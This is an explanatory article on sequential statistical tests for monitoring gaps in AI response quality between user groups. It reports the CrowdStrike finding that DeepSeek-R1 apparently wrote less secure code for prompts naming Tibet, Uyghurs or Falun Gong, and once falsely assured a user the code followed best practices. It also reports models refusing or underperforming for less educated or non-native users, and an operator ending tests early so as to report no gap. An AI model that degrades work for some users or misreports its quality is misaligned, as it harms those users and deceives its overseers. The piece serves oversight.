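# Anytime-valid sequential tests for monitoring quality gaps between user groups in deployed AI systems

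## What a quality gap between user groups is, and how one is monitored

A quality gap is the difference in the average quality of an AI system's responses to two groups of users. For example, a coding assistant might write insecure code more often for one country's customers than for another's, or a chatbot might get more science questions wrong when the user writes halting English. Anytime-valid sequential tests are statistical methods for finding these gaps while a system is in use. They let a monitor check the data after every response and stop whenever the evidence seems sufficient, while keeping the probability of a false alarm below a limit set at the start.

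The monitor may be the company that runs the system, a large customer, an auditor or a regulator. Responses arrive one at a time, each with a group label that records whom it was for and a quality score from a judge (the person, program or model that rates the work). The monitor suspects that one group, the target group, receives worse work, and compares its scores with those of a comparison group. The score can be a grade on a scale, but it is often a yes or no, such as whether the code has a severe vulnerability. For yes-or-no scores, the quality gap, Δ, is the target group's failure rate minus the comparison group's. The monitor must eventually decide whether to raise an alarm, and while it waits, the target group may keep receiving worse work.

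In the running example, 19% of a coding model's responses to the comparison group contain severe vulnerabilities, compared with 27.2% of its responses to the target group. The gap is Δ = 0.272 − 0.190 = 0.082, or 8.2 percentage points.

### The terms of a test

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the data may overturn. The simplest one here is that there is no gap, Δ = 0. However, few systems treat two groups exactly alike, and with enough data a test will detect differences too small to matter. The people running the monitor can therefore choose in advance a tolerance ε, the largest gap they will accept, and test Δ ≤ ε instead. If the tolerance is two points, an alarm means that the gap appears to exceed two points.

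The test can raise an alarm when the null hypothesis is true, or miss a gap that exists. The level α is the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm. At α = 5%, at most about five of a hundred monitors on systems with no gap should raise an alarm. Power is the probability that the test detects a gap that exists, and it depends on the size of the gap and the amount of data. By the usual normal approximation, an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level would detect the gap between 19% and 27.2% about 59% of the time with 250 responses per group, and about 28% of the time with 100. The absence of an alarm from a test with only 100 responses per group is therefore poor evidence of equal treatment.

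### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The two rates come from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released in January 2025. It ran the open-source model directly, so filters on DeepSeek's own app could not affect the results. It compiled 50 coding tasks in ten security categories and added phrases to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a request) about whom the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. It tried 121 configurations of these phrases and sent every task five times under each, for 250 responses per configuration and 30,250 in all. The phrases had no bearing on the coding tasks, so the null hypothesis is that they made no difference.

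Without any added phrase, R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the prompt said the work was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities was 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this rise of 8.2 percentage points as an increase of almost 50%, which is a relative figure (8.2 divided by 19 is 43%). CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. R1 refused 45% of the Falun Gong requests.

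The judge was a language model that scored each piece of code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check it, a human annotator at CrowdStrike scored 85 randomly selected responses using the same framework. The judge's accuracy in identifying vulnerable code was 91%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged responses that were vulnerable with the share of vulnerable responses that were flagged, was 0.89. This is decent agreement, but it implies about eight disagreements in 85, a rate slightly above the gap. Errors that fell more often on one group's code could create or hide a gap of this size.

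CrowdStrike reports that the gap is statistically significant but gives no p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if no gap existed). If each rate comes from one configuration with 250 responses, 27.2% is 68 flawed responses and 19% is 47 or 48. An ordinary two-sided test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.03, slightly below the 5% threshold, and a 95% confidence interval for the gap of roughly 1 to 16 percentage points. This calculation is rough because it treats five runs of the same task as independent and ignores the other configurations that CrowdStrike tried.

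Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had cherry-picked its headline figure, since it gave the rate for one very specific scenario and none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. The comparison with 19% also changes both the industrial control system and the location. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which relays CrowdStrike figures from a Washington Post report, puts the rate for industrial control systems in general at 22.8%. Against that rate, the Tibet gap shrinks to 4.4 points, and with 250 responses per group, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four. The two sets of figures may not be directly comparable. The Post's set also contains a much larger gap, with flaws in 42.1% of the code when the request came on behalf of Islamic State.

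At least one attempt to reproduce the effect has failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gersonkroiz found no noticeable difference between two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control. The first test ran 20 tasks five times each, with a model as judge. The second used 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a benchmark that grades code by automatically inspecting the source text. If CrowdStrike's rates were the true ones, the first test's 100 responses per condition would give only the 28% power calculated above, and the second's 282 would give about 64%. The replication also found vulnerable code in about 85% of baseline responses, against CrowdStrike's 19%, so the two teams were probably not measuring the same thing. gersonkroiz warns that CrowdStrike left out many details of the design and that the replication team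 had no security background.

CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest, since it sells security software and the page that carries the study ends with an offer of a free trial. The figures could still be correct, but this interest, the thin margin and the failed replication are together reasons to treat 19% and 27.2% as a plausible worked example rather than an established fact about R1.

### Gaps by education and fluency

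Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) studied ordinary users, with no political trigger involved. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, they placed a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question, varying the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin, and used a run with no biography as the control. The questions were TruthfulQA's 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B all scored significantly lower on TruthfulQA when the biography described a less educated user or a non-native speaker. The SciQ results were less consistent. Claude's accuracy fell significantly for less educated users, while GPT-4's slight drop could have been chance. The models did worst for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

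Claude also refused to answer less educated foreign users more often, almost 11% of the time against 3.61% in the control. Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking* describes a question about nuclear bombs that Claude refused to answer for a less educated Russian user but answered correctly for a highly educated one. The team presented this work at the AAAI conference in January 2026, but the models date from 2024, so the results are now historical. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also concede that their biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect.

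Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (September 2026), in *Lost in Translation*, used a model to translate real Chinese writing requests into English at controlled levels of fluency, then collected responses from 34 open-weight models to a sample of 5,000 prompts. Spelling and grammar mistakes in the prompts mostly did not carry over into the responses, but a one-point drop on a four-point fluency scale was associated with a loss of 0.04 to 0.14 points in overall quality on a five-point scale, depending on the aspect of fluency. By comparison, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points. The judge was again a language model, and its scores correlated only moderately (0.55) with human ratings.

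*StabilityBench* (2026) lists further cases from health care, including systems that changed their urgency rankings with demographic features. Whether a gap appears can also depend on what the judge scores. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) reports some differences in tone but no refusals when eight identity groups asked for career advice. It used only 30 prompts per identity, so a group that a model refused 5% of the time would still have about a one in five chance of showing no refusals.

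### Why a small gap is easy to deny

A single response cannot show a gap of eight points. CrowdStrike reports a case in which R1, writing PayPal-related code for a financial institution in Tibet, hard-coded secret values, produced invalid PHP and assured the user that the result followed PayPal's best practices. R1 wrote secure code when the same request didn't mention Tibet. But 19% of its baseline responses also contained vulnerable code, so someone defending the model could cite an equally bad baseline response.

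A monitor that compares responses in pairs, one from each group, also needs many pairs to detect a gap. Suppose the two responses in a pair are independent, and 19% of the comparison group's responses and 27.2% of the target group's are flawed. Then the two responses are both flawed or both free of flaws in 64% of pairs. Only the target group's response is flawed in 22%, and only the comparison group's in 14%. The evidence for a gap comes entirely from the difference between those last two percentages.

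Averages are harder to dismiss than anecdotes, but they vary by chance. If both groups had a true failure rate of 19% and the monitor scored 100 responses from each, the target group's observed rate would still be at least 8.2 percentage points higher than the other group's about 6% of the time.

Even when a gap is unlikely to be due to chance, its cause remains uncertain. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code on purpose. It suggests emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject causes bad behaviour elsewhere. Chinese rules require AI services to adhere to "core socialist values", and training R1 to comply may have led it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative characteristics. Tom's Hardware reports other theories from the Washington Post, including covert sabotage, a special effort to win American customers (who received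 the most secure code), and a shortage of good training material from places such as Tibet. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* also mentions deliberate weakening and uneven training data. DeepSeek had not answered the Post's request for comment. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that their own results may come from biased training data and from human raters who reward answers that confirm what they already believe.

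Each of these causes would appear in the scores as a higher failure rate for the target group. A test on the scores can therefore establish that the gap exists, but not what caused it or whether it was intentional. For many purposes the monitor does not need to know the cause, because the target group receives worse code whatever the cause.

### Live traffic and matched prompts

A monitor can gather its data from live traffic, the responses that real users receive. These show the gap users experience on their own tasks and in their own words, and only the scoring adds work. But the groups choose their own tasks, so if the target group's developers ask for harder code, they will see more failures even from a system whose responses don't depend on who is asking. Group labels may also be missing, since many users never state where they come from or how well they speak English.

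Matched test prompts remove the difference in tasks between groups. The monitor writes a request, sends it once naming the target group and once naming the comparison group, and compares the two responses. CrowdStrike and Poole-Dayan and colleagues both used roughly this method, with an unmodified prompt as the comparison. If the two versions differ only in the words that signal the group, a gap beyond chance must come from those words. Each request also yields a pair of responses, whereas in live traffic the monitor has to form the pairs, for instance by pairing each target-group response with the next one from the comparison group. Sequential tests suit both settings because matched responses also arrive one after another, and each one costs money to generate and score.

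A matched prompt measures the system's reaction to a cue, though, and different cues for the same group can give different results. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) uses 14.8 million prompts that seek advice on health, pay and law and signal the user's race by first name, dialect, earlier conversation or plain statement. GPT-5.2's legal advice was more favourable to Black users under some cues and less favourable under others. Across all the tests, the cue mattered more than the group. The shifts in the models' responses correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White users under the same cue, and at about 0.66 within one group under different cues. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports a similar split in two smaller open-weight models. Stating that the user was Black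 increased refusals, while writing the request in African American Vernacular English brought them close to zero. A monitor that relies on one cue may therefore find a gap that its real users don't experience, or miss one that they do.

A compromise is to take real conversations and change only the signal, which keeps the tasks realistic and identical across groups. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) did this by varying the user's name in real ChatGPT chats, although a name is still only a cue to the user's group. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 still includes a first-person fairness evaluation.

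Matched prompts must also go to the deployment that the users reach. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions on China-sensitive topics and found that DeepSeek-R1 deviated from a set of mostly Western models, while the version of R1 hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. That audit concerned the content of answers, not the security of code, but a quality gap could also differ between versions of a model, so a test of one version may give the wrong result for customers who use another.

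## How repeated checking of an ordinary test produces false alarms

Scores from live traffic or matched prompts accumulate over weeks or months, and the people monitoring them will want to check them along the way. An ordinary significance test is designed for a single check, at a sample size fixed beforehand. Checking it repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result, known as peeking, can raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to more than 30%.

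### Why each look adds to the risk

Suppose a coding assistant writes flawed code for 19% of requests from each of two user groups, so there is no gap. After n responses per group, the monitor calculates the test statistic, z, by dividing the difference between the two observed failure rates by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference at that sample size. An ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. An alarm therefore requires a difference of about 10.9 percentage points with 100 responses per group, 6.9 points with 250, and 3.4 points with 1,000.

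As data accumulate, the observed difference tends towards zero, but its standard error shrinks at the same rate, so false alarms do not become rarer. The z statistic keeps fluctuating as new responses arrive, and at every sample size it has about a 5% chance of lying outside the two lines. The guarantee covers only one sample size, chosen in advance. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) requires a monitoring test to have a probability of at most α of ever rejecting a true null hypothesis, however long the monitoring lasts.

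With two looks, the probability of a false alarm is 5% plus 5%, minus the probability that both looks give one. The probability of both depends on how much data the looks share, since the correlation between z after n₁ responses and z after n₂ is √(n₁/n₂). If the second look has twice as much data as the first, the correlation is 0.71 and the false-alarm rate is 8.3%. In an example from University of Washington course slides (2023), the looks come after 10 and 10,000 observations. They share almost no data, so the rate is close to that of two independent tests, 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

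Checking z against a fixed threshold indefinitely is certain to produce a false alarm. The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about sums of independent random values, implies that z keeps returning to values close to √(2 ln ln n) with probability 1. This quantity grows without limit, so z must eventually cross any fixed threshold. The growth is very slow, from about 2.0 at a thousand observations to 2.3 at a million and 2.5 at a billion. Raising the threshold from 1.96 to 3 therefore delays the false alarm but doesn't prevent it.

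### How large the inflation is

Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated the false-alarm rates for practical numbers of looks. The table takes their results as reproduced in Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (2003) and the online textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*. The rate for two looks comes from lecture notes at NTNU, a Norwegian university. All the rates are for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The middle column assumes equally spaced looks at normally distributed data, and the last column assumes a look after every yes-or-no result.

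| Number of looks | Normal data | Yes-or-no results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | |
| 2 | 8.3% | |
| 5 | 14.2% | |
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% | |

The yes-or-no rates are lower because a handful of such results can't be significant, since even five out of five in the same direction gives a p-value of 6.25%. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) reproduced these rates by simulation and found a rate of 26% by 150 results. In a monitor with matched pairs, only pairs with exactly one flawed response count as results. If both groups have a failure rate of 19%, these make up about 31% of pairs, so the 22.7% rate applies after roughly 325 pairs.

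A dashboard that tests the running total of responses daily makes 365 looks in a year. If it scores many responses a day, the normal column is the better guide. Interpolating between that column's values for 100 and 1,000 looks gives about a 46% chance that a system with no gap would trigger an alarm within a year. Half of those alarms would suggest that the target group receives better work. Checking less often helps surprisingly little, as the same method gives about 32% for weekly checks and 21% for monthly ones.

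These estimates assume that the system gives the same number of responses every day. With equal spacing, each late look shares most of its data with the one before, so it adds little risk. If traffic grows quickly, successive looks share less data and the false alarm rate rises. For five looks, the NTNU notes give a worst case of 22.6%, compared with 14.2% with equal spacing. A dashboard that tests each day's responses separately is worse still, because its tests share no data, and would produce about 18 false alarms a year on a system with no gap.

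Simulations of other designs show the same problem. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), on online experiments, found that even a rule that also considered statistical power produced more than twice the promised rate of false positives by 10,000 observations. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which respondents chose at random between two profiles, and found that checking the p-values after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500, severely inflated false positives. Permutation tests, which judge a difference by reshuffling the group labels, have the same problem without a correction for repeated checks.

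A monitor should limit the chance that a system with no gap will ever set off an alarm, so the error rate that matters is the one for the whole series of tests. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) disputes that peeking inflates error rates, arguing that the relevant rate belongs to the inference a researcher reports. On this account, a test at one sample size has its own 5% rate, and the higher rate for the whole series belongs to a different claim. Hiding the earlier, non-significant tests would bias conclusions about the theory but leave the statistical error rate unchanged. This may be a fair point about how to describe a single published test, but it doesn't help with monitoring.

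### Dividing the error rate among planned looks

The simplest remedy is to divide α by the number of looks. With five looks, each test uses a level of 1%, and the probability of any false alarm across the five cannot exceed 5%. The correction is stricter than necessary because it does not account for the data that successive looks share. For 365 daily looks, it raises the z threshold from 1.96 to about 3.8.

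Group sequential designs, developed for clinical trials, account for the overlap. The trial's planners fix the number of looks and calculate thresholds that make the overall false-alarm rate exactly α. Pocock's design (1977) uses the same threshold at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's (1979) starts with a very high threshold and lowers it in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the look number. The table gives the thresholds for five equally spaced looks from *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials* (Lan and DeMets, 1983). If the running example had a maximum of 250 responses per group, the looks would come after 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250.

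| Design | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Look 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected test | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Pocock | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| O'Brien-Fleming | 4.56 | 3.23 | 2.63 | 2.28 | 2.04 |

Pocock's thresholds make a large gap easier to catch early, while O'Brien and Fleming's leave nearly all of α for the last look. The choice can decide a marginal case. Failure rates of 27.2% and 19%, with 250 responses per group, give a z of about 2.2. At the fifth look, that would trigger an alarm under O'Brien-Fleming but not under Pocock.

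Real reviews rarely follow such a neat timetable. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) describes the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which compared propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients. The trial was to have seven reviews with O'Brien-Fleming thresholds. At the sixth, the test statistic was 2.82, above the threshold of 2.23, and the trial ended almost a year early. Critics later noted that the reviews were scheduled by calendar date rather than after equal amounts of data. It was also unclear how the thresholds would have changed if the monitoring board had held extra meetings.

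Lan and DeMets designed the alpha spending function for such cases. The planners choose a function α(t), which gives the total probability of a false alarm allowed by the time a fraction t of the planned data has arrived. It rises from 0 at the start to α at the end. At each look, the monitor calculates t, finds how much α(t) has risen since the previous look, and sets the threshold so that the probability of a first false alarm at this look equals that increase. The calculation uses only past and present looks, so the planners don't have to fix the number or dates of the looks in advance.

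The function α(t) = α ln(1 + (e − 1)t) gives thresholds similar to Pocock's and spends 62% of α by the halfway point. The function 2 − 2Φ(z_{α/2}/√t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z_{α/2} is the ordinary two-sided threshold, gives thresholds similar to O'Brien-Fleming's. At the 5% level, z_{α/2} is 1.96 and this function spends less than 12% of α by the halfway point.

### Why an open-ended deployment rarely fits these designs

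A spending function still needs a planned total, because t is the number of scored responses divided by that total. A clinical trial can use its recruitment target, but a deployed assistant runs until its owner replaces it, and nobody knows in advance how much traffic each group will generate. If the planned total is 10,000 responses and they arrive by March, no α will be left for the rest of the year. If the planned total is ten million, an O'Brien-Fleming function will allow almost no alarms in the early months, when a gap may already be harming users.

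Small errors in the planned sample size are easy to correct. *Sequential Analysis* gives the example of a study that collects 206 observations instead of 198, which lowers the significance level of its last test from 0.0216 to 0.0208. This correction relies on having reserved some of α for a last test, which an open-ended deployment doesn't have. Starting a new test each year at the 5% level would give a system with no gap a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten years.

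The timing of looks must also not depend on the results, so adding a look because z is approaching the threshold breaks this condition. DeMets and Lan report that deliberate abuse can at worst double α, and that the increase is much smaller with the commonly used functions. For a deployed system, the missing total is therefore the more serious problem.

The same problem arises within a single task. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that work through a task in many steps while a second program scores each step. Checking the scores after every step makes false alarms more likely, and nobody knows in advance how many steps the agent will take.

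A monitoring team can divide α among infinitely many looks. If look number k receives α/(k(k + 1)), the shares never total more than α, however long the monitoring lasts. But with daily looks and α = 0.05, the share on day 365 is less than four in ten million, which raises the threshold for z to about 5.1 and requires an observed gap 2.6 times as large as an ordinary test does. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff, 2024) relaxes the individual thresholds by requiring significance at several looks before declaring a result, and extends the method to tests with no maximum length. This can work because, if the expected number of falsely significant looks is 0.15, the probability of three or more is at most 0.15/3, or 5%.

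### Stopping in order to report no gap

An operator who would prefer to find no gap can also exploit the choice of when to stop, most easily by stopping early. In the running example, an ordinary test on 100 responses per group would miss the gap 72% of the time, and the operator could then truthfully report no significant difference.

An operator can get an even better-looking result by waiting for a lucky moment to stop. Suppose the operator compares the two groups' failure counts after every pair, starting with the fiftieth. At the fiftieth pair, the target group has about a 20% chance of having no more failures than the comparison group, despite the gap. The chance of this happening at the fiftieth pair or any later one is about 33%. The operator could then stop and publish figures in which the target group appears to do at least as well.

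Outsiders would struggle to detect an operator who stops testing at a favourable moment, especially if only the operator holds the later responses. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the same problem in research, where people who stop when a result becomes significant rarely report it, it is hard to tell from the data alone, and nobody can enforce a ban.

One safeguard is to publish the stopping rule before the data arrive, such as a closing date or a number of scored pairs, and then report the result whatever it is. The other is to use an anytime-valid test, which remains valid whenever the operator stops. Even then, an operator who wants to claim that the gap is below the tolerance ε must reverse the test, so that it rejects the hypothesis that the gap is ε or larger. Repeatedly checking an ordinary version of that reversed test would produce more false reassurance, just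 as repeated checking of the original test produces more false alarms.

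## The sequential probability ratio test for a gap of known size

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) lets a monitor test for a gap without fixing the number of responses or a schedule of checks in advance. The statistician Abraham Wald devised it in April 1943, according to *Testing randomness* (2019), and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The monitor must first state two exact hypotheses, one with no gap and one with a gap of a particular size. After every pair of responses, the monitor calculates the ratio of the probability of the data so far under one hypothesis to their probability under the other, and stops when this ratio is large or small enough.

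### The likelihood ratio, pair by pair

In the running example, the null hypothesis is that both groups have a failure rate of 23.1%, the midpoint of 19% and 27.2%. The alternative is that the comparison group's rate is 19% and the target group's is 27.2%. A pair in which only the target group's response is flawed has a probability of 0.272 × 0.81 = 22.0% under the alternative and 0.231 × 0.769 = 17.8% under the null hypothesis. Such a pair therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.24, which is weak evidence for the gap. The evidence from independent pairs is combined by multiplying their likelihood ratios or, equivalently, adding the logarithms.

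| Flawed responses in the pair | Probability with the gap | Probability without it | Log likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target group's only | 22.0% | 17.8% | +0.215 |
| Comparison group's only | 13.8% | 17.8% | −0.250 |
| Both | 5.2% | 5.3% | −0.032 |
| Neither | 59.0% | 59.1% | −0.003 |

The running total starts at zero. The monitor stops and raises an alarm if the total rises to ln((1 − β)/α), or stops and accepts the null hypothesis if it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). β is the accepted probability of missing the assumed gap, so the power is 1 − β. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the boundaries are ln 16 = 2.77 and ln 0.21 = −1.56. Thirteen pairs in a row in which only the target group's response was flawed would trigger an alarm, and seven in a row in which only the comparison group's was flawed would lead the monitor to accept the null hypothesis.

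### Where the boundaries come from

*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT course notes, gives a short derivation of the boundaries. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio reaches B. Every sequence of pairs that ends in an alarm is then at least B times as probable with the gap as without it. Summing over these sequences shows that an alarm is also at least B times as probable with the gap as without it. If α′ is the test's actual rate of false alarms and β′ is its actual rate of missed gaps, then 1 − β′ ≥ Bα′, or α′ ≤ (1 − β′)/B. The same argument for a lower boundary A gives β′ ≤ A(1 − α′). If the ratio always landed exactly on a boundary when the test stopped, both inequalities would be equalities, and setting the error rates to their desired values α and β would give B = (1 − β)/α and A = β/(1 − α).

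In practice the ratio usually jumps slightly past the boundary, which is called overshoot. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) notes that Wald's boundaries therefore don't guarantee the target error rates α and β exactly. They guarantee only that the actual false-alarm rate α′ is at most α/(1 − β), that the actual missed-gap rate β′ is at most β/(1 − α), and that the two together don't exceed α + β. In the running example, the individual limits are 6.25% and 21.1%. The actual rates are probably lower, at roughly 4.6% and 18%, because a single pair can add only 0.215 to the total.

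A monitor who needs a firm guarantee can use 1/α and β, here 20 and 0.2, as the boundaries for the likelihood ratio. Ville's inequality limits the probability that such a ratio ever reaches a given value, so each error rate stays within its limit. These boundaries lengthen the test on average by about 22 pairs if the gap exists and 9 if it doesn't. Fischer and Ramdas remove some of this added length by cutting off the overshoot and scaling up the earlier steps to compensate. Their version never stops later than the test with boundaries 1/α and β, and in their simulations it needed fewer observations than Wald's approximate test.

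### How long the test runs

By Wald's identity, the expected number of pairs before the test stops equals the expected total at the stopping time divided by the average contribution of one pair. In the running example, a pair adds 0.0095 on average if the gap exists and subtracts 0.0096 if it doesn't.

If the gap exists, the test ends with a total near 2.77 with probability 0.8 and near −1.56 with probability 0.2, so the expected total is 1.91. Dividing by the expected change per pair, 0.0095, gives about 200 pairs. If there is no gap, the expected total is 0.05 × 2.77 − 0.95 × 1.56 = −1.34, and the expected change per pair is −0.0096, which gives about 140 pairs. A fixed one-sided test at the same level, with 80% power, needs about 324 pairs. On average, the sequential test uses 38% fewer pairs than the fixed test when the gap exists and 57% fewer when it doesn't.

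These are averages, and the SPRT has no maximum length. It will end eventually, but between 15% and 20% of tests on a system with this gap would run past 324 pairs. A team that could collect only 324 pairs would have to stop those tests without a decision.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any test whose two error rates are both no higher than the SPRT's needs at least as many observations on average as the SPRT, whether the null hypothesis or the alternative is true. The MIT notes call this result unexpectedly strong, since one might expect to shorten the test under one hypothesis by lengthening it under the other.

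Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma (2025), in *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality*, prove a related result for a coin that favours either heads or tails by a known amount. The best rule is to keep tossing until one side leads by a fixed number, then choose that side. They represent any rule as a set of stopping points on a grid of heads and tails, and change it step by step into this one without making it worse. In the running example, a monitor who knew that one group received worse code, but not which, could wait until one group had seven more flawed responses than the other, and would pick the wrong group about 4% of the time. But this rule can't test for the absence of a gap, because even on a system with no gap, one group would reach a lead of seven after about 138 pairs on average.

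The theorem applies to independent observations from one unchanging distribution, and each hypothesis must specify that distribution completely. *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) notes that a test with two likelihood-ratio thresholds is in general not optimal without conditional independence. The theorem also gives no guarantee about the test's average length when neither hypothesis is true.

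The lower boundary is awkward for a deployed system because reaching it ends the test while the system is still serving users. A monitor can remove this boundary by setting β to 0 and stopping only if the likelihood ratio reaches 1/α = 20. Statisticians call this a test of power one because it is certain to detect the assumed gap eventually. If there is no gap, the test has at least a 95% chance of never stopping. In the running example, it takes about 315 pairs on average to detect the gap, compared with 200 for the test with a lower boundary, which can miss it.

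### When the baseline rate is unknown

People monitoring a system rarely know the failure rate that two equally treated groups would share, and model updates or new kinds of task can change it. In the running example, an alarm threshold of 20 keeps the false-alarm rate within 5% even if the assumed baseline is wrong or the shared rate drifts. The bound holds because, if both groups have the same rate p, each pair multiplies the likelihood ratio on average by 1 − (0.23(p − 0.231))², which is never more than 1. This requires the null rate to be midway between the two groups' rates under the alternative. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (Choi, 2026) gives the general condition that the expected ratio for each new observation must stay at or below 1 under the true distribution.

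However, the power depends on the baseline. If the true rates were 40% and 48.2%, the gap would still be 8.2 points, but the test with boundaries 2.77 and −1.56 would detect it only about 49% of the time, by a diffusion approximation.

The baseline causes more serious trouble if the monitor scores only the target group and compares it with a historical rate of 19%. If a model update raises the failure rate to 25% for everyone, the same approximation gives about a 60% chance of an alarm even though there is no gap. Scoring both groups over the same period avoids this but requires more responses. When the gap exists, a test of 19% against 27.2% on the target group alone needs an average of about 96 responses, compared with 400 responses in 200 pairs.

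A monitor can also remove the baseline from the test by discarding every pair with two flawed responses or none. If there is no gap, the target group's response is the flawed one in half of the remaining pairs, whatever the shared rate. If the rates are 27.2% and 19%, it is the flawed one in 61.4% of them, so the test now compares 50% with 61.4%. An exercise in the MIT notes treats pairs of patients in a blood pressure trial the same way, testing 50% against 60%. Discarding pairs increases the test's expected length by only about one pair under either hypothesis.

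The 61.4% figure depends only on the odds ratio, which is the odds of a flaw in the target group divided by the odds in the comparison group. Here the ratio is 1.59. Robbins (1974), in *A Sequential Test for Two Binomial Populations*, proposed a test of which of two groups has the higher success rate, with an error probability that depends approximately on the odds ratio alone. The paper also covers groups observed at different rates, as they often are in live traffic.

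Discarding pairs works less well when the tolerance is in percentage points, because the monitor would again need to know the baseline failure rate. With a tolerance of two points, the largest acceptable share is 53% when the failure rates are 19% and 21%, but 67% when they are 2% and 4%. *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* (Turner and Grünwald, 2022) uses e-values to extend sequential tests of two yes-or-no streams to more general null hypotheses.

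### When the gap is not the assumed size

Even with the right baseline, the test compares only two gaps, zero and 8.2 points, and the true gap may be neither. Choi shows that evidence for the alternative hypothesis grows on average when the alternative is closer to the truth than the null hypothesis is. Distance here is Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. An alarm therefore shows that the data fit a gap of 8.2 points much better than no gap, but it doesn't establish that the true gap is 8.2 points.

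Suppose the true gap is 4.1 points, half the assumed size. The two hypotheses are then about equally far from the truth, so the running total has no tendency to rise or fall. In the running example, the test would raise an alarm about 36% of the time and would take about 226 pairs on average, more than under either hypothesis. With a gap of two points, it would raise an alarm about 15% of the time. Otherwise, the monitor would report no gap, although one existed.

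*Optimal sequential procedures with Bayes decision rules* (2008) treats finding the shortest test at such an intermediate value as a separate problem, called the modified Kiefer-Weiss problem. Solving it would shorten the test at one chosen value but would leave the size of the gap unknown. The usual fixes instead replace the single assumed gap with a range of possible gaps.

### Averaging over possible gaps

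The mixture SPRT calculates a likelihood ratio for every gap in the range and takes a weighted average:

Λ̄ₙ = ∫ Λₙ(Δ) w(Δ) dΔ

Here Λₙ(Δ) is the likelihood ratio after n pairs for a gap of Δ, and the weights w add up to 1 and must be fixed before the data arrive. If there is no gap, each ratio has an expected value of 1, so their weighted average does too. Ville's inequality therefore applies to the average, and an alarm threshold of 1/α still keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α. *Empirical Bayes Multistage Testing for Large-Scale Experiments* (2022) traces the method to work by Robbins in 1970.

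For pairs with exactly one flawed response, the average can be exact and needs no baseline. Let q be the probability that the flawed response is the target group's, and give equal weight to every q from 0 to 1. If h of m such pairs count against the target group, the mixture is

Λ̄ = 2ᵐ h! (m − h)! / (m + 1)!

If 61.4% of these pairs counted against the target group, as expected in the running example, this ratio would reach 20 after about 580 pairs, including the discarded ones. It puts much of its weight on values of q that are implausible or would mean that the comparison group received worse code. If the monitor instead spreads the weight evenly over values from 50% to 75%, which covers odds ratios up to 3, it raises the alarm after about 410 pairs. A test that assumed the correct gap would need about 317, so a sensible choice of weights removes most of the extra pairs needed when the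 gap is unknown.

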